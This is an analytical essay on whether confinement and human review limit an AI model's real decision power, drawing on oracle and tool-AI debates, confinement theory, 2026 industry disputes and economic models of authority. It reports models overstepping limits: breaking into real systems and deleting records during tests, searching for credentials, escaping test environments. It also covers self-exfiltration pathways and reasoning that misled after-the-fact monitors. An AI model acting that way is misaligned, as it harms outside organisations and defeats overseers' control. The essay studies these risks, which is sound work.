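# Whether Confinement and Independent Review Limit an AI Model's Decision Power

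## The claim that a confined, reviewed model has little power

Confinement and review are two ways of limiting what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. A *confined model* is an AI model without *execution access*, the ability to cause effects directly by running code, using tools, reaching a network or holding credentials such as passwords. It produces text or other output, which has no effect until someone else acts on it. Under review, a *reviewer* (a person, a body or a second system) checks that output before it is used. Some developers and users of advanced AI argue that a model under both limits has little practical authority, however capable it is, because people still make every decision.

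Suppose a foundation receives an application to fund a flood-warning system. A confined model reads the file and drafts a recommendation to fund or decline the project. A reviewer checks the draft against the file and can send it back. The foundation's board then votes. The board is the *decision-maker*, meaning it has the right to accept or reject the model's recommendation. If the board votes to fund the project, staff sign the contract and pay the money. The model does not vote or handle the money.

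The argument that the model has little power here goes roughly as follows:

1. Effects require action. Nothing in the world changes until someone or something acts.
2. The model cannot act, because it has no execution access.
3. A reviewer checks every output before anyone uses it.
4. The reviewer is independent, both of the model and of anyone who gains by approval, and is able to refuse.
5. So the model's authority over what happens is small.

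Few would dispute that effects require action, but a written recommendation can be the reason people act, so what follows from this premise depends on who receives the advice. Whether the model can act depends on how it is confined, since a model whose drafts feed automatically into the payment system effectively has execution access. Checking every output requires enough reviewer time and rules that keep drafts from reaching board members before review. The reviewer's independence depends on what they know apart from the draft and who pays them. Their ability to refuse a draft depends on the pressure they face, such as whether a refusal would delay a grant round that everybody wants finished. The conclusion also depends on the board, which has ceded no decision power to the model if it would have voted the same way without a draft.

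The argument also has a logical gap. Its premises, that effects require action and that the model cannot act, show only that staff will be the ones to pay the money. They do not show whether staff would have paid it if the draft had recommended the opposite. Review closes part of this gap, because a reviewer who can refuse removes bad recommendations. But suppose five applications are all sound and the money covers only one. The reviewer would pass a draft in favour of any of the five, so review does not determine which one reaches the board with a recommendation. This is a *judgment call*, a choice with more than one defensible answer, which no test can settle. The argument is much stronger where an output has one right answer. If the draft contains a budget total, the reviewer can add up the column again and stop a wrong total, however persuasive the surrounding prose.

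The word "review" also covers activities with different functions. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for operational measures that work before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for governance and for examination after the fact. On their account, oversight can prevent a failure only through a control. An annual audit of the foundation's past grants is oversight and does not stop any payment, whereas the check on a draft before the vote can stop one if a refusal actually halts the process. They also describe automated systems in which a human is present to tick a box, but which were not designed to respect that person's judgment.

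Another of their examples is an automated production line with human quality control, which can be drawn as two systems, one checking the other, or as a single system with a human inside. The choice matters for any claim about authority. The foundation can likewise be drawn as a model that writes and people who supervise it, or as one system in which the model, reviewer, board and staff together allocate the money. If it is drawn as one system, the useful question is how much the system's behaviour changes when the model's contribution changes.

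### Decision power

That quantity is *decision power*: how much the final decision changes when the model's recommendation changes and all else stays the same. For a choice between two options, A and B, it is

D = P(A chosen | model favours A) − P(A chosen | model favours B)

where the first term is the probability that the decision-maker picks A when the model's output recommends A, and the second is the probability that the decision-maker picks A when the output recommends B. Let A be funding and B declining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board funds 70% of applications when the draft favours funding, and 40% of the same applications when the draft favours declining. Then D is 0.7 − 0.4, or 0.3. If no draft ever provokes the board into doing the opposite, this has a simple reading. Out of a hundred applications, the board would fund 40 whatever the draft recommended, decline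 30 whatever it recommended, and go along with the draft on the remaining 30. A D of 0 means that the recommendation makes no difference, and a D of 1 that it settles the matter every time. (D can fall below zero, if a board distrusts the model enough to vote against it.)

These must be the *same* applications. Suppose that half of all applications are strong, and that the board funds 90% of the strong ones and 10% of the weak ones. The model, judging separately, recommends funding at the same rates, but no board member ever opens its draft. The foundation's records would show that the board funded 82% of the projects the model favoured and 18% of the others. This gap of 0.64 would appear even though the model had no decision power, because the board and the model responded to the same merits. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence that a model is in charge. Measuring D properly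 takes an experiment, or something close to one, in which comparable boards get the same file with opposite recommendations.

The definition also shows what a review must do to reduce the model's power. Suppose D would be 0.6 if every draft reached the board, and the reviewer withholds half of all drafts, favourable and unfavourable alike, so that the board decides those cases unaided. D is then 0.3. If the reviewer withholds a share *r* of drafts in this way, D falls to (1 − *r*) times its original value. A reviewer who passes everything without comment leaves D unchanged, however long the review takes. Ideally, reviewers are more selective and mostly stop the drafts that are wrong. D then falls most in the cases where following the model would do the most damage.

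D does not account for stakes. A D of 0.3 over a $20,000 grant shifts $6,000 on average, while a D of 0.05 over a $40 million dam shifts $2 million. D also does not account for who chooses what the board votes on. If the model has already cut 300 applications to a shortlist of 20, D could be zero in every vote the board takes, even though the board never considered the other 280. A yes-or-no vote does not record the size of the grant or its conditions, which the draft may have set.

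D also does not distinguish a board that read the model's reasons and found them good from one that practises *deference*, which means adopting a recommendation because the model made it, without assessing it independently. An adviser is supposed to have some influence, and a foundation that wanted D to be exactly zero would have no reason to use the model. D does roughly measure how far real authority (effective control over the outcome) has shifted away from the board, which keeps formal authority (the right to decide) throughout.

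### Oracles and tool AI

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines the safety of what it calls an *oracle*, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Even a perfectly confined oracle must give answers to be useful. A sufficiently knowledgeable one might use those answers to talk its keepers into giving it more control, through bribery, blackmail or feigned benevolence, or might give answers whose side effects lead to its release.

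Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, started from ordinary software instead. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints, reprinted in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the group had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. He thought programmers could separate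 the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, and so could have it present the summary instead of acting.

Karnofsky distinguished this kind of tool from an oracle in a box. As he understood discussions of the oracle, it has aims of its own, and people try to confine it by force. A tool has no aims and therefore no reason to trick anyone. His case for safety thus rested on the absence of a motive, and hardly at all on confinement. The present-day argument about confined models combines the oracle's confinement with the tool's reliance on a user to decide, but it often drops the requirement that the user see the runners-up and their scores. A board that receives a draft recommending one project and mentioning no others has less information to decide with than a driver using Google Maps.

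He also considered the objection that a tool would need to gather data, which is also a kind of action. He answered that the tool could propose the data collection for humans to approve, and that they could drop particular steps of this review once those steps had proved reliable. One commenter under the reprinted objection trusted approval less, and wrote a few lines of mock program in which the user asks for peace on earth, the program reports its leading action and prompts the user to press Enter, and two years later only crickets are left.

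In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), a founder of the group under criticism, argued that the phrase "just make suggestions" does not yet specify a design. To explain a plan, a program needs some model of the user and some criterion for choosing among explanations, and that criterion can go wrong. In an illustration he borrowed from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The system only answered the question, but its answer brought about the outcome it forecast. The case is contrived, but it directly challenges the inference from "cannot act" to "has little effect".

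Yudkowsky's point about checking seems more practical. The chess computer Deep Blue's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a search tree of billions of positions. If a planning system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm for themselves even that the protein will fold as predicted. A laboratory can at least make the protein and test it, but the foundation's board has no such test available before it spends the money. Yudkowsky also conceded that he had tried to work out precisely what people gain, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and had not got far. D answers that question only in part, because it measures how much influence survives approval but doesn't explain where that influence comes from.

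The two men also disagreed about what developers would build. Karnofsky held that tool mode ought to be the default picture of advanced AI, and a later forum post, *can we evaluate the tool versus agent agi prediction*, identifies this as a claim concrete enough to test. Yudkowsky replied that much software already acts without human approval, from the code that adjusts a car's fuel mix to high-frequency trading programs, because human advice is usually too expensive or adds too little. Chatbots that only return text fit Karnofsky's picture fairly well, but companies now also sell many agents that write and run software, which do not fit it. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a longer argument for this shift from tools to agents. It also warns that an oracle's responses might steer users towards asking easy, useless questions, a form of influence that D would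 not measure at all.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing in public about who should decide. In October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at the AI developer OpenAI, told a Harvard audience that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, reports that he urged listeners to reject this view, which he said people hold because it seems inevitable to them, whether or not they like it. Ball published the lecture on November 18 as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). The essay gives his own opinion, not his employer's.

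A week later, Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, a rival developer, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The article also cited on-the-record remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many other cases humans should stay in charge even if they decide worse. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* had raised as one possibility an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, as the foundation does on a much smaller scale. By contrast, Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have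 agency over the future. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called the suggestion that he favours surrendering free will "absurd", and distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes him as calling it "a terrible idea" to hand governance to AI. He said he had mixed views on letting AI do a particular job from start to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he thinks more AI agency is clearly desirable in many such cases because it would save lives, but that he would accept limits on AI that builds more powerful AI. He also accused unnamed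 rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without doing anything different in their products.

The two camps may not differ much. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and reports that Axios stood by its story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the Axios framing uncharitable and Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. He adds that some delegation has clearly happened already, citing as proof the coding agent he had running. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reads Amodei's writing, and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders, as inconsistent with the denial.

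Whatever Amodei privately believes, his distinction is useful for examining the foundation, because the case does not fall cleanly on either side of it. Drafting a recommendation is a task that a model can complete from start to end, while deciding who gets the money is a small piece of governing. Confinement and review are supposed to keep the two separate by having the model write the draft and the board vote on it. They succeed if D is near 0. If D is near 1, the model is in effect allocating the foundation's money, even though it has only completed drafting tasks and nobody decided to give it that power.

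## What removing execution access prevents

A language model only produces text. When an AI agent sends an email, the model writes a request in an agreed format (a *tool call*), and an ordinary program reads the request and sends the email. Execution access therefore comes from the software around the model, and a developer removes it by disconnecting the programs that carry out the model's requests. The model's knowledge and tendencies stay the same.

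Without a payment tool, the model can write "pay the applicant $20,000" but no money moves. Removing the listed tools achieves little, though, if the model can still run code, because it can often build its own, such as a script that fills in the bank's web form. Cutting the network connection limits that code to the machine it runs on. Removing credentials helps even when the network stays open, since a program without the bank password can read the bank's public website but can't access the account. The model must also be unable to find credentials it wasn't given. Anthropic cites, as an example of reckless behaviour, a case in which its model Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials.

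Lasting memory, the ability to keep notes from one session to the next, is a less obvious form of execution access. Without it, the model starts each draft from the application file alone, so it cannot pursue a goal across forty applications that it could not achieve in one. Staff at the foundation can accidentally restore this memory by putting the model's drafts from last year into this year's files.

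### Direct acts, speed and unrequested acts

Some actions cannot be undone. Money sent to a fraudulent applicant, or records an agent deletes while tidying a database, may be gone by the next morning. When a model is confined, a staff member takes the last step before any such loss and can decline to take it. This is true whether the bad output comes from a mistake, a forged application that misled the model, or an aim the model picked up in training. Few other safeguards work equally well against all of these, because most depend on someone first working out what has gone wrong.

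Confinement also slows the rate of action, which reduces the number of bad acts that occur before anyone notices a fault. That number is roughly the rate of action multiplied by the time it takes to notice. Suppose a fault makes the model approve every application, and someone spots it after one eight-hour working day. An agent with a payment tool could have paid all 300 applicants, at a cost of $6 million if each grant is $20,000. Staff who prepare three contracts an hour would have paid 24 applicants, or $480,000. These figures are invented, but the gap would be large under most assumptions, and it exists even if the staff never question a draft.

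Removing execution access also prevents a model from taking actions that nobody requested. A model with an email account might conclude that an applicant is a fraud and write to the police. A confined model can reach the same conclusion, but the accusation appears in a draft, which a member of staff reads before any outsider does. Acting on it would require that person to take a step they had not planned, which tends to make them question the accusation first.

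Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which centres on its model Claude Opus 4.6, sets out eight pathways by which a misaligned model, roughly one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could create the conditions for a catastrophe. In one, the model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it up) to an outside server and runs there. In another, it starts an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's machines. A properly confined model could do neither unless a person did it on the model's behalf. Anthropic's August 2026 report treats these two as the most likely routes to irreversible harm from internal use, so confinement blocks pathways where a late discovery would help least.

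Removing execution access does less to prevent the other risks. A confined model could still write code with a hidden weakness, tamper with an experiment's analysis, or slip bad examples into data meant for training later models, though each of these works only if someone uses the output. It could also do consistently poor work on safety research or slant the information that reaches government officials, neither of which requires any access beyond being asked for the work.

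### The channel that confinement leaves open

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) defined the computer security problem of confinement as keeping a running program from transmitting information to any other program except its caller, meaning whoever asked it to run. He had in mind a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants an answer back without the program's owner learning the data. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program could encode the data in the bill for its services, which the owner sees. It could also vary how hard it works the machine, in a pattern that another program can detect from the machine's performance. Lampson called this second kind a covert channel, a term still used for channels that nobody intended for communication.

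For a model that gives advice, the most important words in the definition are "except its caller". Lampson had to make this exception because a confined program, like an oracle, is useless if it cannot return an answer. A complete solution to his problem would guarantee that the foundation's model passed information only to the member of staff who asked for the draft, but it would not limit what that person did next.

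The foundation could make the remaining channel very narrow by forbidding free text and accepting only the number of the application that the model recommends. Picking one application out of 300 takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits of information, little more than a single typed character. A message that short leaves no room for flattery, hidden code or a misleading summary. But it can still direct $40 million to a dam, because limiting a channel's capacity places almost no limit on how much depends on the message.

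Lampson also noted that confinement has to be transitive, meaning that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second program must be confined too. The same reasoning applies to programs that read a model's output, even if the model never calls them. A developer cannot establish that a model is "non-executing" by examining the model alone, because the term describes the whole chain from the model to the world.

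If a staff member asks the foundation's model for a short script to rank applications by score, pastes it into a spreadsheet and runs it, the script has that person's permissions. These probably include the shared drive and an email account, which is more access than a careful developer would have given the model directly. In other cases, no person handles the model's output before it takes effect, as when drafts feed automatically into the payment system. The foundation might also use a second AI model to notify applicants by email and give it the drafts as instructions. The confined model could then, in effect, send email, although nobody had connected it to an account.

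All of this happens on a large scale at AI companies. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code in the company's production codebases. Code is text, so Claude could write it without any tools, and it would still run on Anthropic's systems if somebody merged it. Anthropic also uses its models to generate data, and where that data is used for training, one model's text helps shape the next model's tendencies.

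Putting a person between the model and execution limits the model's decision power only if that person decides whether to run what the model produces. Someone who pastes whatever arrives acts like a slow tool call, so the model's decision power for that step is close to 1. Whether people can realistically read what they paste depends on how much there is and how hard it is to check.

### How far written advice carried in a laboratory

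If people must carry out a model's advice, their skill limits what the advice can achieve. A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 measured this limit in a field where it should be severe. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled a difficult piece of virology. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the leading large language models of the time as well. Participants worked alone, were trained only in safety and in using the models, and had to work out which materials they needed. The models were confined in the sense relevant here, because they could only write and took no part in the physical work.

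*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between people with and without access to models on the main outcome, completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the comparison could have missed quite a large effect. Other measures leaned toward the group with models. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with models than without. Pooling the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that access to a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible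 interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest handicap to a large advantage.

Participants with models came to think less of the help they were getting, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource.

The models did well on written biology tests, but their advice barely changed the result when inexperienced people had to act on it. This looks like good evidence for the confinement argument. The natural explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words.

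A November 2026 reanalysis of the data by researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND partly undercuts this explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on one task whose planning stage needed no manual skill. In the original coding, 56 people with models requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. That rate points to a serious practical barrier, but many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Going by what people used in their last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 with a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%.

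So the manual work was probably less of an obstacle than it had seemed, and wrong advice more of one. The 41% may overstate how well novices can do, since those with a sound plan could also have been better at lab work. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the others would have failed anyway. Their other finding, which matters more for a confined model, is that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly worded questions less well. Defects in the models therefore made the advice worse in 2025, and developers have since reduced those defects without giving a model any access to a laboratory.

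The trial is a limited guide to advice in general, because laboratory work is about as demanding a test of written instructions as one could design. The foundation's staff need no unusual skill to sign a contract, so they face no comparable obstacle to carrying out a recommendation once the board has agreed to it.

### When the confinement was not there

The argument so far assumes that a model described as confined really is confined. Four incidents at Anthropic in 2026 show how this assumption can fail. Anthropic disclosed three of them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in a longer assessment in September.

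All four happened during tests of how well Claude models could attack computer systems. The instructions gave the model a fictional scenario and a target, and stated that it had no internet access. But it did have access, because of a misconfiguration in test environments built by an outside partner. In runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, the models broke into real organisations' systems. In one case, a model mistook a real company for its similarly named fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

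The fourth incident happened in January, but nobody noticed it until Anthropic found it in August. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but missed a further set of transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Six of the 141,000 runs produced the first three incidents, so a gap in confinement usually didn't lead to an incident like these. This is reassuring about the typical run, but less so about an arrangement that is argued to be safe because the model cannot get out.

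The false statement in the instructions may have made matters worse, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. Anthropic at first explained the incidents in roughly this way, but later decided that the explanation was too generous. The models had plenty of evidence that the internet was real and tended to interpret it in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the most serious case with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped once it realised that its target was real, though in most reruns it kept going.

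Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught them reliably. But a set of monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case. They accepted the model's reasoning that nothing around it was real, so the text itself influenced the review meant to check it.

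Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. This seems right, so none of this counts against confinement itself. The mistake was believing that the environments were isolated. A blocked attempt to connect from inside the environment is at least some evidence that a model has no internet access, but telling the model so is not.

Working isolation can also fail. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that OpenAI then revealed that its own models were responsible, having broken out of an isolated test environment. Sometimes the people running a test grant access deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute had given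 Mythos 5 internet access before the model took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. All of these cases could be described as "only a test environment", but the model's actual access differed a great deal between them.

### Limited access in risk reports, and use inside the laboratories

AI companies rely on restricted access when they explain why a model is safe enough to use. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions at "very low but not negligible". Much of the argument rested on evidence that the model had no harmful aims, but it also relied on restricted access and human review. The company expected to give the model no more security permissions than a single employee has. Staff had to review code by hand before it entered shared codebases. No critical part of the company's research commonly ran on Claude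 without frequent human participation and review. Anthropic rated this last factor as weak and expected it to grow weaker as automation spread.

Anthropic's August report covers a stronger system, known only as Model 2, which the company uses internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plan to release it and, citing the cybersecurity incidents, had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic still thought its arguments would probably support "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain of them.

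*Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, a critic, gives the fullest account of the August report's details on monitoring. He describes code review by another Claude model and infers that humans no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. If he is right, one of February's safeguards had largely disappeared within six months. One of the company's monitors covers a quarter of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might take a consequential action, and researchers read about 50 flagged runs a week. He also says the report discloses a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

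As Mowshowitz reads the report, Anthropic excludes from its monitoring any step in which the model makes no tool call, on the theory that such a step cannot be dangerous. The case for confined models relies on the same theory. Mowshowitz objects that a model might use those steps to plan or to persuade the user of something, and nobody would look. The exclusion saves effort, and most of the omitted steps are surely harmless, but it relies on the assumption that influencing a reader does not count as an effect.

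Public descriptions of limited access often concern who outside the company may use a model. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to certain customers, but wrote in April 2026 that its own staff used it heavily for coding, data generation and other work as an agent. According to the Mythos 5 system card, which Anthropic published in June, only a small number of trusted partners would get that version, which lacks some of the safeguards on the general release. SiliconANGLE reports that Model 2, which no outsider can use, is "heavily used" inside the company. Restricting a release protects the public from misuse by strangers, but does not reduce what a model can reach on its developer's own network, where models are likely to get many of their most powerful forms of access first, as Anthropic acknowledged in its February report.

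Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define *internal deployment* as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They note that such a system may have different safeguards and permissions from the public version, and that outsiders know very little about this. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI raised a similar concern in September 2026, telling reporters that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have actually used the model, as Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Some staff are also uneasy. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast.

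Tests before internal use are short. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A day is not long enough to observe what a model does over long, networked tasks, so Anthropic learned about some of the risks of giving the model access only after it had done so.

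The government pathway in the February report most resembles the foundation's arrangement. Anthropic describes a model that steers government decisions towards its own interests by shaping the information and ideas that reach important officials, which it can do without tools. Anthropic considers the danger small mainly because it found no sign that the model has such aims. It rates monitoring as a weak safeguard here because the company sees little of what its customers do. It also cites "restricted affordances", by which it mostly means that governments adopt new technology cautiously and that AI models aren't known for being highly reliable, though the phrase suggests missing tools or permissions. Both of these conditions can change without anyone connecting a model to tools or other systems. Anthropic therefore makes its assessment conditional on no major government relying on Claude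 so heavily that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions.

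## How an adviser influences decisions it does not make

In Anthropic's government pathway, officials would take all the actions themselves, for reasons the AI model had helped supply. Researchers in economics, political science and statistics have studied this kind of influence for decades, usually in subordinates, committees or lobbyists. Four of their theoretical models describe different sources of influence, and a fifth describes how a suspicious reader can cancel it.

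### Knowing more than the decision-maker

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines when a boss who has the right to overrule a subordinate will decline to do so. The answer depends on who has the information. In the model, a principal (here the foundation's board) and an adviser face several projects that look alike at first. At least one would be a serious mistake, so neither party would choose without information. The board learns what every project is worth to it with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The adviser learns what every project is worth to the adviser with probability e, and then recommends its favourite, which may not be the board's.

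An informed board picks the project it likes best and does not need the recommendation. An uninformed board does best to accept it, because the adviser's favourite has positive expected value for the board, while choosing nothing is worth zero and choosing blindly could be disastrous. The adviser therefore has real authority when it is informed and the board is not. If the board is informed with probability E and the adviser with probability e, this happens with probability (1 − E)e. For an adviser with e = 0.9, that is 0.45 if E is 0.5 and 0.81 if E is 0.1, although the board's formal authority is the same in both cases.

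In this model, an adviser who has learned nothing admits it, since a blind recommendation might turn out badly for the adviser too. A language model asked for a draft may well produce one even if it has learned nothing. If drafts are still good enough on average to be worth following, a board with E = 0.1 would follow 90% of them, including the 9% in which neither party had learned anything.

The board sets E by choosing how much effort to spend on learning. It gets B, the value of its favourite project, if it learns the truth, and can expect αeB if it learns nothing, where α (the *congruence* of the two parties) is the share of B that it gets on average from the adviser's favourite. The gain from learning is therefore (1 − αe)B, which shrinks as the adviser becomes better informed or its preferences move closer to the board's.

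As an example with invented numbers, suppose that B is 1, α is 0.8, and reaching a probability E lowers the board's payoff by E²/2. The board then does best to set E to 1 − 0.8e. If the adviser is informed half the time (e = 0.5), E is 0.6 and the adviser has real authority in 20% of cases. If a better model raises e to 0.9, the board cuts E to 0.28 and the adviser has real authority in about 65% of cases. If the board had kept checking as hard as before, that share would have been 36%. Most of the increase therefore comes from the board's sensible decision to read less, and none of it required giving the model more access.

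Other pressures on E are easy to recognise in the foundation. A board with more files has less attention for each. Urgency has a similar effect: Aghion and Tirole show that the shorter the useful life of a decision, the more cursory the principal's investigation, and they mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they only got involved once it arrived. Sharing the responsibility can also lower E, because each of several board members may count on the others to have read the file. (If the cost of checking rises steeply enough with effort, the extra readers help after all.)

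Aghion and Tirole also see an advantage in a boss who is too busy to check. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so they conclude that a firm does best when its boss is somewhat overloaded and interferes less. This argument applies poorly to a language model, which doesn't read an application less thoroughly because the board rejected its last draft. If the model's effort stays the same whatever the board does, a board that stops checking saves time but loses control without gaining any extra effort.

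A record of refusals is hard to interpret because advisers with very different amounts of influence can be refused equally often. In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the board is informed with probability E, the adviser is informed with probability e, and both prefer the same project with probability α. An informed board overrules an informed adviser whenever they differ, so refusals occur with probability Ee(1 − α). If e is 0.9, a board with E = 0.1 and α = 0.8 overrules its adviser 1.8% of the time. So does a board that is always informed and whose adviser shares its preferences 98% of the time. The first adviser has real authority in the 81% of cases where it is informed and the board is not, while the second never has it. Aghion and Tirole add that anyone counting refusals must allow for subordinates who don't propose what they expect the boss to reject.

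If one of the candidate projects would lose it money, an uninformed board can partly protect itself by refusing to approve anything until the adviser has ruled that project out. This works only with what economists call hard information, which the board can verify once it has it, such as a budget total. Soft information, such as a statement that the applicant's team seems committed, is not enough because the board can only believe or disbelieve it.

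The management scholar Nicolai Foss applied the distinction between formal and real authority to AI agents in a November 2026 essay, *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?*. Heil (2026) summarises and quotes the essay in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*. Foss starts with a manager who formally approves an investment while the person who gathered and analysed the information decides in practice. He then supposes that an AI agent gathered the information. He grants that an AI agent is not a subordinate with incentives in the usual sense, and that following one is not necessarily bad, since it may catch errors that people would have missed.

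Foss thinks real oversight requires expertise, independence of judgment, and effective authority, by which he means time, access to information and freedom from pressures that make approval automatic. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, expertise and time make a high E, the board's probability of becoming informed, easier to achieve. Their model leaves out independence of judgment because it assumes that whatever the board learns is true and complete. Foss points out that a reviewer who adopts the agent's assumptions before looking at the evidence may work conscientiously and still provide little scrutiny. Heil saw a small case of this in a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot, where users checked that an answer had sources but not whether the sources were up to date, so their effort hardly raised E.

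E may also fall over the years. Foss recalls Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 analysis of automation, in which people remain responsible for unusual cases but lose the routine practice that taught them to handle those cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue similarly that extended use of AI agents weakens the skills overseers need. Theirs is a position paper, and how fast those skills decline in a given job remains an open question.

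### Choosing what comes to a vote

Even a fully informed board can get an outcome it didn't want if it can only accept or reject proposals. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed local referendums in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback fixed by law applies, which might be last year's budget or no budget at all. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the official, whom they call the agenda setter, knows the voters' preferences and wants the largest budget that will pass. They also assume a single vote and no uncertainty.

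The same logic applies to a single reviewer. Suppose the foundation's reviewer thinks that flood projects should get $10 million a year. They now get $14 million, and will keep getting it if the reviewer rejects the model's draft, which proposes $7 million. A reviewer who cares only about how close the budget is to $10 million will accept the draft, because it is $3 million away and the current budget is $4 million away. A budget of $10 million was also possible, but nobody proposed it. The draft could have gone as low as $6 million without giving the reviewer a reason to reject it.

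If the current budget had been at 1, the reviewer would have refused anything below −1. The worse the fallback, the more a setter can get approved. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, although a cost-benefit analysis would lead to the same new bridge either way. They also suggest that zero-base budgeting, which makes an agency justify its whole budget afresh, may lead to higher spending on programmes that nobody is willing to close, because it makes rejection so unattractive.

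The fallback for a reviewer who rejects an AI's draft is often a delay. If that delay means missing the deadline for the whole grant round, the reviewer might rate the fallback at 10 or 20 on their scale. Almost any draft would be better than that, so the reviewer has a reason to approve the draft even if nobody threatens them.

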